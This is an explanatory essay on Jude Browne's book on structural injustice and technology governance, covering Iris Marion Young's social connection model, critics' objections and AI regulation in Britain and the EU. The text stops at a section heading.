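# Jude Browne's "Political Responsibility and Tech Governance": its argument and its reception

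## The book and the theory of injustice it starts from

*Political Responsibility and Tech Governance: AI, Repro-tech and Structural Injustice* is a book by Jude Browne, a political theorist at the University of Cambridge. It concerns structural injustice, which is harm to a social group that results from many people and institutions acting within accepted rules, not from one wrongdoer. Browne studies this harm in artificial intelligence and in "repro-tech", her term for reproductive and genetic technologies such as egg freezing, embryo testing and gene editing. In the book's *Introduction* (2025), she asks how politics might deal with the wider social changes that come with these technologies, and proposes to go beyond the usual arguments about which developer or user was reckless, incompetent or negligent. Her main example is the United Kingdom.

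Cambridge University Press published *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* (Browne, 2025) online on 21 February 2025 and in print on 20 March. The book seems to have come out later than planned, since the retailer iMusic listed its release date as 30 June 2024.

Browne came to the subject from the study of gender and work. According to a short University of Cambridge biography, *Professor Jude Browne*, she studied social and political sciences at Clare College, Cambridge, from 1996 to 1999, held several research fellowships and took up a Cambridge teaching post in 2007. She now heads the Department of Politics and International Studies and is on leave from directing the Centre for Gender Studies. The earliest book listed on her department page, also titled *Professor Jude Browne*, is a 2006 study of sex segregation in the labour market. The latest, still in preparation with Phil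 Parvin, is on lay governance.

The book has four chapters between its introduction and conclusion. In *The Problem of Structural Injustice*, Browne develops her own account of structural injustice from the work of the American political theorist Iris Marion Young and the objections of Young's critics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Ground Truth*, she argues that fault-based rules such as the European Union's AI Act are vital but largely leave AI's structural effects unaddressed, and that Britain's "pro-innovation" policy also fails to address them. *Repro-tech and the Genetic Supermarket* covers the coming market in embryo selection and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the British fertility regulator, which she thinks has some promise as a model for governing other technologies. *Putting the Public into the Public Body* sets out her proposal to give lay people a central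 place in public bodies, the regulators and similar state institutions that work at some distance from ministers.

Browne had published much of this before. In the front matter of *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* she lists four publications that carry parts of the book or some of its ideas. In the oldest, the article *The Regulatory Gift*, Browne (2020) coined a term for governments' open reshaping of regulation in favour of the regulated industry. Two more appeared in 2023, an article on the "untraceability" of structural injustice in the journal *Contemporary Political Theory* and a chapter on AI in the collection *Feminist AI*. The last is a chapter on regulatory public bodies in *Structural Injustice and the Law*, which Mantouvalou (2024) edited with the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. A version of the untraceability article is also Browne's chapter in *What Is Structural Injustice?*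 (Browne and McKeown 2024), which she edited with the political theorist Maeve McKeown.

### Guilt and political responsibility

Young (1949–2006) taught political science at the University of Chicago. She set out her theory in a May 2003 lecture at the University of Kansas, *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young 2003), and at greater length in *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011. The idea of structural injustice is older than her work, but Young popularised the term, as the survey article *Structural injustice* notes. In *What is Structural Injustice?*, a review of the Browne and McKeown collection, Jugov (2025) places the concept at the core of many current debates in political philosophy.

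Part of the theory comes from the political thinker Hannah Arendt's work on guilt. In her chapter for Browne and McKeown, Browne reports Arendt's view that to find someone guilty is to single out a person, group or institution for an act that was legally or morally wrong. Guilt in this sense is of little use for a harm that thousands of people produce together while behaving as everyone expects them to. Arendt distinguished guilt from political responsibility, which people bear in common.

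Young adopted Arendt's broad sense of "political", which covers people acting together to form public works and institutions, with the state as one important means among others. But she did not think that belonging to a political community was enough to make people responsible. In her view, they are responsible because of something they have done or left undone, even if what they did was blameless.

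### The story of Sandy

Young opened her lecture with the invented case of Sandy, a white single mother of two who rents a run-down flat in the centre of an American city. A developer buys the building to turn it into condominiums. Sandy spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus to her job as a sales clerk in a suburban mall, so she takes the eviction as a chance to move closer to work.

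An agent at a flat-finding service goes out of his way to help Sandy, but the few flats to let near the mall are very expensive. Most of the suburban flats she can afford are on the other side of the city from her work, and in the city itself she finds few decent ones in neighbourhoods where she thinks her children would be safe. Either way the bus journey would be long, so she puts some of her rent money towards a car. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work, where the children will have the bedroom and she will sleep on a sofa bed. Then the landlord asks for three months' rent as a deposit, as landlords typically do. She has already spent her savings on the down payment for the car, and she now faces homelessness.

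Her situation could arise without anyone wronging her. The agent was diligent, the sale was lawful and the deposit was customary. Browne accepts that a real case might well include a nasty landlord or an inadequate government policy, but says such faults would not fully explain what happened.

Young considers Sandy's situation an injustice rather than bad luck because social arrangements cause it. Sandy has a steady job and plays by the rules, so her trouble does not come from any failing of her own. It is also predictable. In a city with a healthy capitalist economy and no large-scale non-profit housing, decent homes will be too few and too expensive for people on low wages. This shortage results from the normal working of planning, building, lending and land-use regulation.

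Young grants that some people will contest this claim, and she assumes it for the rest of the lecture. In a footnote she compares her view with that of the "luck egalitarians", philosophers such as Ronald Dworkin who think that society should compensate people for disadvantages that are not their fault, including those caused by sheer bad luck. She thinks the distinction between bad luck and social causes is very important to a theory of structural injustice, but says she lacks the space to defend it. This leaves a gap in her argument, because a reader who does not accept the distinction has been given no other reason to treat Sandy's case as a matter of justice.

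Young does explain how a harm can have social causes without being any particular agent's doing. Her account draws on several social theorists. One is the sociologist Peter Blau, from whom she took the idea of society as a space of positions that stand in fixed relations to one another. The tenant, the owner of apartment complexes and the head of a zoning board each occupy such a position. Each position opens some options and closes others, and Sandy experiences hers mostly as a constraint.

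These positions persist only because people keep acting from them, a point Young took from Anthony Giddens. Sandy, for example, wants to live in the suburbs partly because the people around her think of suburbs as comfortable and city centres as unsafe. When enough people act on that belief, the suburbs get better schools and shops while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and resources, until the belief comes true. The market then prices Sandy out of the suburbs that she, like the people around her, has learned to want.

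Young took the remaining parts of her theory from Jean-Paul Sartre. Past decisions have lasting physical effects, so highways and rail lines that planners laid down long ago still determine which jobs people can reach from which homes. Separate choices can also add up to a result that nobody wanted. Presumably no one intends, for example, that many people in a city should go short of food and dental care to pay the rent.

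### Liability and social connection

If Sandy has suffered an injustice, it is hard to blame any one person for it. Young considers the landlord who sold the building. He could have kept it or made sure that Sandy had somewhere else to go, but neither law nor custom expects this of landlords, and expecting it would itself be a structural change that gave owners more influence over who lives where. Some of the professionals who buy the new condominiums may know that purchases like theirs push out poorer tenants, but no one can show that any one purchase made Sandy's landlord sell.

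The search for a culprit follows what Young calls the liability model. Under this model, people assign responsibility by finding the agent whose action caused the harm, checking that the agent acted voluntarily and knew enough about the situation, and then blaming or punishing that agent or demanding compensation. The agent can be a company or a government. Young includes strict liability in this model, where a court can hold someone liable for a harm they did not intend or could not control. Strict liability does not involve blame, but it still involves reviewing past events, and finding one party liable usually clears the others.

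Young did not want to abolish any of this. She says that banks that refuse to lend in certain districts and landlords who let their buildings decay deserve blame and some form of punishment. But she claims that a general shortage of affordable housing would remain even after all of them had been punished.

For that remainder, Young proposed a second conception of responsibility, which she called political responsibility in 2003 and later the social connection model. People share responsibility for a structural injustice because their ordinary actions help to keep the process going, even though they cannot trace the outcome to any particular thing they did. Since no one is to blame, pointing to one contributor does not absolve the others. Victims share the responsibility too, and Young thinks they should often take the lead, because they have the most at stake and can see how a proposed remedy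 would work in practice.

The two models also differ in how they treat background conditions. A crime or a civil wrong departs from a background that everyone takes to be acceptable, and punishment or compensation is supposed to restore it. In Sandy's case, the background itself is the problem. Because the process that produces it is still going on, responsibility under the social connection model is forward-looking and aims to change that process. History is used to understand how the situation arose rather than to find perpetrators.

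Young leaves fairly open what anyone must do about the injustice. She distinguishes a duty, which a person fulfils by performing the required act, from a responsibility, which is for bringing about an outcome and leaves people to judge for themselves how to pursue it. They also have to pursue it with others, since no individual can change a housing market alone. Young also had a practical reason to avoid blame. People who are blamed become defensive and look for someone else to accuse, which makes it harder for them to work together.

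Browne gives her own summary of Young's position in the book's appendix, *Legal, Moral and Structural Actions, Injustices and Responsibilities*, where she divides the liability model into a legal and a moral part. In condensed form:

| | Legal responsibility | Moral responsibility | Political responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Liability | Liability | Social connection |
| Injustice | Traceable breaches of the law | Traceable breaches of social norms | Untraceable consequences of what masses of people, groups and institutions do |
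| Ground of responsibility | Fault or liability, direct or indirect | Fault or liability, direct or indirect | Connection to the background conditions of the injustice |
| Who can bear it | Any individual, group or institution at fault or liable | Any individual, group or institution at fault or liable | Any individual, group or institution with such a connection |
| Kind of demand | Duty to follow the law | Duty to follow existing moral norms | Discretionary, not a duty |
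| Direction | Backward | Backward | Forward, with an eye to the past |

Browne's summary of Young is a little firmer than Young's 2003 lecture. Young said that tracing is impossible "in most cases", but Browne writes of untraceable consequences without that qualification, and her own theory depends on the stricter reading. Browne also describes people as acting on political responsibility "at the level of civil society". Young did look to citizens' movements, but in the lecture she also called state institutions often a most effective means of changing structures, provided that communities actively support what governments do.

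Young herself raised the objection that such a theory can seem to make nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Most people take part in many processes that harm somebody, and it may be more reasonable for them to worry only about those whom their actions plainly affect. She replied with four considerations to help people decide where to put their effort: connection, power, privilege and interest. Connection is the basic one. People are responsible for injustices to which their own actions contribute, not for all the suffering in the world. Those who cannot respond to every such injustice should choose the ones over which they have some power. Privilege differs from power. A well-off home buyer has little influence over the housing market but gains from it and could bear the cost of change, and so has a special responsibility to help. Interest is strongest among the victims, and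 Young wanted their voices to have particular influence in movements for change.

These considerations help a person choose among causes, but not judge how much action is enough. Young also provides no authority that could enforce a shared responsibility when nobody takes it up, whereas under the liability model a court can at least order a named party to pay.

Browne acknowledges that Young did not work on the governance of technology. She begins with Young because she thinks most current work on the subject is still confined to liability, and Young's theory lets her explore what lies beyond it. Throughout the book, Browne pursues a question she takes from Young and uses as the subtitle of her first chapter: where no one is liable, who is responsible?

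## Why Browne says structural injustice cannot be traced to anyone

In Young's theory, nobody can trace a structural injustice to particular agents. Browne thinks readers tend to overlook this point, and her answer starts from it. In her chapter for Browne and McKeown, she makes this "untraceability" the defining feature of structural injustice. She argues that if an injustice has no traceable culprit, the political response should be to stop looking for one and address the injustice another way.

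### Structural actions

Browne uses the term "structural actions" for the ordinary actions, habits and expressed beliefs behind a structural injustice. They are legitimate in their time and place, and their connection to the injustice is so convoluted that people can only speculate about it. Renting a flat could be a structural action, and so could telling a friend that a neighbourhood is unsafe. These innocent choices add up to a public harm. Browne compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand in reverse, since Smith described how selfish choices in a market add up to a public good that nobody intended.

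Fault-based injustice, by contrast, comes from traceable breaches of laws or moral norms. Because laws and norms vary, the same conduct might be a structural action in one society and a wrong in another. Browne does not require certainty about causes, since even simple causal claims can be mistaken and courts rely on conventions about what evidence is good enough. She claims that structural connections are too tangled to trace even by those conventions.

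The idea has a precedent outside Young's work. Bufacchi (2024) points out in *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?* that the peace researcher Johan Galtung had already distinguished direct violence, which has an identifiable perpetrator, from structural violence, which nobody can trace to a person.

Most theorists let structural and fault-based injustice overlap, because real cases usually contain some of each. Browne separates them for political reasons. People easily dismiss a harm without a culprit as misfortune, and she wants them to recognise it as injustice. She also thinks the distinction helps people see which parts of a problem they can deal with by finding someone at fault and which need a different remedy.

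Browne's scheme covers traceable wrongs and untraceable consequences, but not traceable harms that society accepts. For example, when a developer buys a building and the tenants have to leave, anyone can trace the eviction to the sale, yet the sale breaks no law or accepted norm.

### Four objections

The philosophers Madison Powers and Ruth Faden list human trafficking, police misconduct and voter suppression as familiar examples of structural injustice. They doubt that anyone can neatly separate injustices with fairly innocent causes from those that involve exploitation. Browne agrees that poverty drives people into the hands of traffickers and that the two may be hard to separate. But trafficking a person is a traceable wrong, she says, so it belongs under the liability model. Her reply classifies actions rather than whole situations, which makes the distinction easier to defend. But one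 case can then contain both kinds of injustice, and someone still has to judge how much harm would remain without the wrongdoers.

Christian Barry and Kate Macdonald think that Young defined liability too narrowly. They imagine ten people who push a rock down a hill, where it crushes a car. Any five of them could have moved it, so no one person's push was necessary, but all ten are liable. Browne accepts this and says that all ten would already be liable under Young's version of the liability model, which includes strict liability. Barry and Macdonald also argue that agents can be liable for a harm they did not intend, if they could reasonably have foreseen it and avoided it without great difficulty. The rock example does not settle that point. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni makes a similar argument, in work that Browne describes as the most difficult challenge to Young's argument.

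Sangiovanni adapts a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. Fifty million switches send current to a machine that tortures a man, and each switch also turns on the lights in somebody's house. No single switch makes a discernible difference to his pain, but together they make it severe. The householders know they contribute, and the only way they can have light without contributing is to organise to rewire the network. Sangiovanni thinks structural injustice works in much the same way. People whose small choices help keep a social group in an inferior position are guilty of a kind of indirect discrimination if they have reasonable alternatives and do not care about the effect.

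Browne replies that torture is nothing like the normal, accepted background Young had in mind, and that the wiring makes the connection far too direct. Whoever set up the machine is plainly liable, the householders are an identifiable group, and they can solve the problem by changing their lighting. People have no comparable way to opt out of the housing market.

Part of this reply does not answer Sangiovanni. Browne describes the householders as ignorant at first, although Sangiovanni stipulates that they know what they are doing. The known wiring sets his case apart from structural injustice, but the lack of an individual way out does not, because Sangiovanni also builds in the need for collective action. Reviewing Browne and McKeown, Jugov calls Browne's chapter excellent but argues that the difference is that the householders know exactly how to stop the harm, while people who take part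 in global capitalism or racism do not. This is a better defence, but it is weaker wherever the remedy is well known.

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's last book, argues that if a person ought to act against an injustice and doesn't, she has done something wrong once the time for acting has passed. Young's forward-looking responsibility would then turn into guilt.

Browne gives the example of Rosa, who rents a house in suburban London with her partner and children because she works in the centre, while other people in the city are homeless. Homelessness has many sources, including family poverty, failing schools, abusive relationships and mental illness, and nobody could show what Rosa's tenancy contributes to any one person's homelessness. She could campaign for affordable housing and persuade others to join her, but Browne does not think she is at fault if she only votes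 for politicians who promise to tackle the problem.

Rosa may also be connected to injustices other than homelessness. Browne asks how many of them Rosa should have to take up, and tries out figures from 2,000 to 20,000. She argues that Nussbaum's view would require Rosa to take up all of them, which would make politics impossible. Browne calls this the "liability scale problem".

The scale problem shows that Rosa cannot owe a full effort against every injustice, but she might still be at fault if she ignored them all, just as someone who cannot give to every charity may be at fault for never giving to any. Nussbaum could defend this weaker claim, and Young might even have accepted it. According to Jugov, Catherine Lu, another contributor to the collection, holds that Young thought people who neglect their responsibility deserve criticism, even though Young avoided the language of blame.

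### Imperfect political responsibility

Browne therefore needs a kind of responsibility that makes a real demand on people without giving them thousands of duties. She takes the idea from Jeffrey Reiman, another of Young's critics. Reiman argues that Young has no theory of justice to distinguish injustice from bad luck, so helping Sandy might be no more than helping an innocent person who is suffering. Browne rejects this because she thinks people's responsibility for structural injustice comes from their contribution to it, not from pity. But she takes up Reiman's passing suggestion that such a responsibility might be an "imperfect duty", which requires people to do what they can without prescribing particular acts.

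Browne supports the idea with Amartya Sen's work on human rights. Nobody can do everything needed to secure everyone's rights, so Sen asks each person to consider seriously what difference they could make and then act sensibly on the answer. He thinks this is more productive than assuming people owe nothing to those they have not harmed.

Browne calls her version imperfect political responsibility. Under it, what people should do about a given injustice depends on their place in the social structure and their resources, and can range from little or nothing to a sustained campaign. This flexibility matters for the victims, who share the responsibility and would find a strict duty hardest to meet. Browne presents this account as what Young meant by political responsibility, though she notes that Young calls it a duty in one passage of her last book and denies that it is one in another.

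Young defended holding people responsible for a contribution that nobody can trace. She thought it was fairly easy to see who takes part in a structural process, but hard to match one participant's actions to one victim's harm. A tenant in a crowded city is plainly part of the demand for housing, even if no one can say whom that tenant displaced. Browne relies on the same idea when she quotes McKeown's view that people reproduce a structure simply by acting within it.

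But Browne's definition of structural action requires less than this. It includes anything that people "might speculate" is connected to an injustice. In the book's appendix, Browne makes this "structural speculation" part of the responsibility and describes structural actions as "potentially connected" to the injustice. A possible connection is a good reason to investigate, but it is hard to see how it could make anyone responsible. Relying on it also weakens her reply to Reiman, where she used contribution to separate responsibility from charity.

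Goodin and Barry, in *Responsibility for Structural Injustice*, argue that people should take a stand against structural injustice even when doing so is likely to be futile, and that this view is already common in practice. A duty to take a stand may avoid the difficulty, because it would not require anyone to show what their own conduct had caused.

### From untraceable to traceable

Browne treats political responsibility as a stage that comes before dealing with any injustice, structural or fault-based, whereas Young keeps it apart from legal and moral responsibility. Her example is the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg's speech at the 2018 UN climate conference. Thunberg had the structural aim of changing how whole societies live, but she also called on companies and states to stop abuses that people can already identify and to accept new laws and norms. In Browne's reading, Thunberg used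 political responsibility to bring about liability, a combination that Young's theory does not allow for.

The appendix presents the relationship a little differently. There, Browne makes political responsibility a general category with three kinds inside it. In condensed form:

| | Legal responsibility | Moral responsibility | Discretionary structural responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | Traceable illegal acts | Traceable breaches of social norms | Consequences of masses of untraceable structural actions |
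| Kind of demand | Duty to obey the law | Duty to follow existing moral norms | Structural speculation and imperfect responsibility |
| Direction | Backward, with an eye to the future | Backward, with an eye to the future | Forward, with an eye to the past |
| How the injustice may change | May revert to a moral injustice | May become a legal injustice | May become a moral injustice |

She also lists the state among those who should act on structural responsibility, whereas her summary of Young left it to civil society.

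Browne sees the last row of the table as her main addition to Young's theory, which she finds too static. She illustrates it with climate change. The broadcaster David Attenborough told Parliament in 2019 that people had not known fifty years earlier that they were changing the climate. Browne goes further, saying that they could not have known, so their polluting habits were structural actions at the time. Research then revealed the connection. Moral expectations followed, such as recycling plastic, and campaigners can turn these into law, for instance a ban on some uses of plastic. Machine learning may have a similar effect by revealing patterns in the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people. Browne adds that the opposite change could also happen, for example when opaque AI systems make harm harder to trace.

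Some injustices may never become traceable. Browne wants society-wide measures for these. Such measures can include legal requirements on people and institutions that no one has shown to be at fault.

The climate example depends on a looser sense of "traceable" than the one Browne used against her critics. Scientists linked emissions in general to warming, and people could form norms about emissions without anyone linking one driver's exhaust to one family's flooded house. By that looser standard, much of what happens in a housing market is already traceable, and Rosa's case looks less clear than Browne suggests.

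Whether an injustice can be traced also depends on whether anyone investigates it. In *Liability, commitment and moral responsibility*, a University of Vienna master's thesis, Herrmann (2026) applies Browne's model to the garment industry. He suggests that monitoring company bosses could show whether they put profit before their workers' safety. If they did, their conduct would be traceable and blameworthy. He says such monitoring is slow and expensive but possible.

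### Powerful agents

McKeown thinks Young paid too little attention to power. In her chapter of the volume she co-edited with Browne, she divides structural injustice into three types. It is "pure" when nobody intends it or could foresee it and no agent can remedy it. It is "avoidable" when the harm is foreseeable and some agents could remedy it but fail to. It is "deliberate" when powerful agents keep it going because they benefit. McKeown gives the example of clothing multinationals that lobby and set industry standards to keep sweatshop labour cheap.

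McKeown classes housing deprivation, Young's central example, as avoidable. Her evidence comes from the sociologist Matthew Desmond's study of eviction. In American housing courts, 90 per cent of landlords have lawyers, but only 10 per cent of tenants do. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases. Governments know of such remedies, and McKeown concludes that those who could act and do not are morally responsible. She doubts that any injustice is purely structural, although she thinks climate change may be.

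In the same collection, Mantouvalou tells the true story of Marcell, a young father who worked as an agency cleaner in Newcastle. In 2015 he earned £6.70 an hour, the legal minimum, for fifteen hours a week. He hoped to become a security officer but could not afford the £220 licence application, and he once lived on noodles for five months to buy a carpet for his son's visits. As in Sandy's case, nobody seems to have broken the law, but Mantouvalou identifies legal rules that help explain why workers like Marcell are so easy to exploit. In one leading case, a woman had worked at a business through an agency for three years, and the business replaced her as soon as she was off sick. The court acknowledged that agency workers have little protection but decided she could not claim her rights against the business.

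Browne concedes in a footnote that her theory is in tension with these chapters, which she thinks treat readily traceable injustices as structural. The disagreement is partly about words, since she could move many of their examples into the fault-based category. Bufacchi gives her some indirect support when he worries that McKeown's deliberate type brings back individuals' intentions and so loses what was most distinctive about structural injustice.

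The avoidable type is harder to place because it falls into the gap in Browne's scheme. A landlord who charges the market rent and a government that declines to fund legal aid may break no law or accepted norm, even though anyone can foresee the result. Marcell's story also raises a practical difficulty. Mantouvalou remarks that Sandy's story is too general for anyone to check which laws contributed to her situation, so the injustice may only look untraceable. Browne's chapter gives no test for when a search for causes has gone on long enough, and a company or government under scrutiny will always have an interest in saying that it has.

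Jugov finds the arguments about powerful agents compelling. She warns that if states and political elites get a "free pass" for what they neglected in the past, they will have less incentive to act in the future.

The same worry applies to large technology companies. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that the race for high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems, pushes smaller laboratories and work on less widely used languages to the margins. Some conduct in this race is plainly fault-based. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company's team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve the results for Llama 4. But most researchers mean well and follow normal practice, and Branford and Kraft cite Browne's earlier work on AI when they caution against looking only for a wrongdoer. They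 then side with McKeown, arguing that the injustice is avoidable because the harms are now foreseeable and the leading companies have the power to change the system. On their view, these companies therefore bear a greater share of the responsibility.

Browne can agree that a company with more power should do more, because imperfect responsibility depends on resources. But she lets the company judge what doing more means, and she follows Young in refusing to measure anyone's share of responsibility. A firm that profits from the existing system could do very little and claim to have used its discretion. Discretion alone is too weak a requirement for companies of this size, and Browne's theory is effective only if the state also imposes the legal requirements she allows for.

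Two recent proposals would make the demand stricter. In a conference paper, Russell (2026) replaces Young's political responsibility with "duties of superintendence" to monitor and manage social systems in the light of justice. These duties fall on citizens and institutions, and especially on states and other powerful actors. Those who neglect them can deserve blame even if no one is culpable for the harm itself, which preserves much of Nussbaum's objection.

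In *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, Guljar (2026) defends Young's model but finds it intolerable that nobody should face consequences. He proposes "transformative sanctions", punitive measures meant to disrupt an unjust structure, whether or not the target deserves punishment. He acknowledges that the procedural safeguards need more work. They would matter a great deal, because a company could be sanctioned this way without having broken any rule.

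## What fault-based rules miss in AI and reproductive technology

Browne values fault-based rules for AI, and describes the EU's AI Act as by far the most comprehensive attempt to locate or deter those directly responsible for AI's harms. But she complains that politicians give too little thought to what AI does to a society when everyone follows the rules.

Browne illustrates the difference with a 2018 death in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across the road. The car still needed a human safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television show. Whether Vasquez was guilty of negligent homicide is a question of liability. Browne's structural question, which no verdict on Vasquez could answer, is what decisions people will still make for themselves in the future, and why that matters.

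### Ground truth

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled. To build a program that recognises cats, developers collect photographs, pay people to mark the ones with a cat in them, and adjust the program until its answers match the marks. They then test it on labelled photographs it has not yet processed. The labels are the program's "ground truth", a phrase Browne uses in her chapter title.

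People make "ground truth" labels for a purpose, though the name suggests a plain fact about the world. *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes such datasets as limited, arbitrary and marked by the culture of the teams that built them. Högberg (2026) goes further and treats any ground truth as one of many that a project could have had. Developers choose whom to observe, when and where, and which features to record. People must also define and apply the categories, and developers often leave these choices out of their reports.

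This matters more when the label is "good employee" or "high medical need" than when it is "cat". Nobody can read those labels off a photograph, so developers use something they can measure instead. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, give the example of an algorithm that American hospitals use to choose patients with complex needs for extra outpatient care. Its developers used medical costs to measure need. The algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

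Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered the problem in 2019, calculated that correcting it would raise the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. (Himmelreich and Lim present these figures as the proportion of Black patients who got help and the proportion who should have, which is a different quantity.)

Himmelreich and Lim then ask why spending on Black patients is lower. Doctors may respond less to Black patients because of unconscious stereotypes. In many parts of the United States, Black patients live further from medical services, and Black Americans trust the medical system less than other groups do. Each of these factors could lower spending even if no doctor were consciously racist and no programmer meant harm.

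The case contains both of Browne's kinds of injustice, or something close to it. An identifiable company chose the label, researchers showed what was wrong with it, and a regulator could order the company to use a better one. The lower spending would remain, because such an order would not address causes such as the distance between rural Black neighbourhoods and hospitals.

### Amazon, Loomis and the black box

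Browne also discusses a recruitment tool at Amazon. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had begun work in 2014 on a program to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on CVs received over ten years, most of them from men, so it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected these faults but could not rule out that the program would discriminate in other ways, and Amazon gave up the project. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

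If Amazon's recruiters had relied on the tool, a woman it rejected could have brought a discrimination claim, and the defendant would have been obvious. The ten years of CVs used to train it are harder to deal with. They reflected who had studied engineering and who had thought it worth applying, and Amazon's rivals were presumably recruiting from much the same people. A ban on biased tools would stop a company from making the gender imbalance worse, but it would not correct the imbalance that already existed.

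Her second case is *State v. Loomis*. Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and referred to his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk to the community. The company that sold COMPAS kept its method secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how it was calculated. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016 because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also said that a score must not decide a sentence and that reports containing one must include a warning to judges about its limitations.

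COMPAS was opaque because its owner wanted it to be, and a legislature could have required disclosure. Neural networks, which Browne discusses in a section on the "black box" and untraceability, can remain opaque even with full disclosure. A network computes its output using millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and engineers can inspect every one of them and still be unable to say why the network turned down a particular applicant.

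This kind of opacity supports Browne's theory less than it may seem to, because it hides the reason for a decision but usually not which company built the system or which employer used it. The law can make either of them pay without an explanation of how the network works, just as strict liability already requires no proof of carelessness.

Browne's argument is stronger when many organisations use such systems at once. Himmelreich and Lim point out that crime data reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. If a city's courts, landlords and employers all buy scores based on such data, someone from a heavily policed district may be refused by all of them, and suing one landlord would not help much. This could happen even if each score is lawful and about as accurate as its seller promised.

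### Jobs that nobody offers

Browne also treats the replacement of human labour as a structural matter. She is more interested in the shrinking of the whole realm of "jobs for humans" than in familiar examples such as driverless cars replacing drivers. She discusses John Maynard Keynes, who wrote about "technological unemployment" in 1930, and the economist Carl Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. Their figure referred to work that machines might be able to do and was not a forecast of job losses.

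A more recent example, not Browne's, shows how hard a liability rule would be to apply here. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to people never being hired, not to layoffs. They named AI as a possible cause, but higher interest rates or heavy hiring during the pandemic might also explain some of the gap.

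Employment law mostly protects people who have a job or have applied for one. A dismissed worker can ask a tribunal whether the dismissal was fair, and a rejected applicant can allege discrimination. If a company never advertises a post, there is no applicant, and nobody can say who would have got it. The company has usually done nothing wrong, since firms are free to decide how many people they need. A liability rule could still hold an employer liable for using AI to screen out older applicants, for example, but nobody would be liable for the 1.5 million.

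Governments could respond in other ways, such as subsidising the hiring of new graduates or taxing companies to fund retraining. These measures do not depend on finding anyone at fault, which supports Browne's case for looking beyond liability. However, the example also shows that her theory leaves much to be established. A shortfall against a trend is an injustice only if it falls unfairly on some social group, and a remedy aimed at AI would need evidence that AI contributes to the shortfall, not just the possibility that it does.

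### British and European rules

Britain has relied mainly on voluntary principles and existing regulators. In 2018 a House of Lords committee report, *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?*, advised against general AI legislation for the time being and proposed a voluntary code with five principles. Under the code, AI should serve the common good, and it should be intelligible and fair. It should not diminish people's privacy or data rights. All citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI, and nobody should give AI autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

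Two of these aims, the common good and mass education, are structural and go well beyond the conduct of any one developer. But a voluntary code gives nobody in particular the job of achieving them. Himmelreich and Lim object to AI ethics codes in general on similar grounds. They argue that companies can adopt codes for show or reduce them to box-ticking, and that professional associations often have no means of enforcing the codes they adopt. They accept that a public commitment has some value, since outsiders can hold an organisation to it.

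The government's 2021 National AI Strategy was a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower". The 2023 white paper *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them within their own fields, at first without any new statutory duty. Browne objects that this approach neglects structural injustice, and dividing the work by field does make some of it easy to overlook. A financial regulator can examine lending and an equality regulator can examine hiring, but neither is responsible for examining what happens to people who are refused both loans and jobs.

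The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025, which relaxed restrictions on decisions made entirely by machines while keeping safeguards such as the right to contest such decisions.

The EU, by contrast, has a general statute, the AI Act, which became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, including hiring tools like Amazon's. Providers must examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for hiring tools.

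Browne is only partly right to describe the EU AI Act as fault-based. Its duties apply before any harm occurs, to companies that have done nothing wrong, and in that respect they resemble the society-wide legal requirements she favours. The Act also obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", which can include harm to society as a whole. But it mostly deals with one system at a time. An inspector can check whether a hiring tool is biased, for example, but the Act does not require anyone to consider how many hiring decisions a society should hand over to machines.

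The EU has scaled back its plans for liability. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive remains, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers software, including AI, and allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This does much to address the black-box problem, but victims can claim only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination or a missed job alone.

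The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. All these liability proposals make it easier to hold someone responsible for a particular event, but none would help with a harm that was not caused by a particular event.

### Structural injustice in AI ethics

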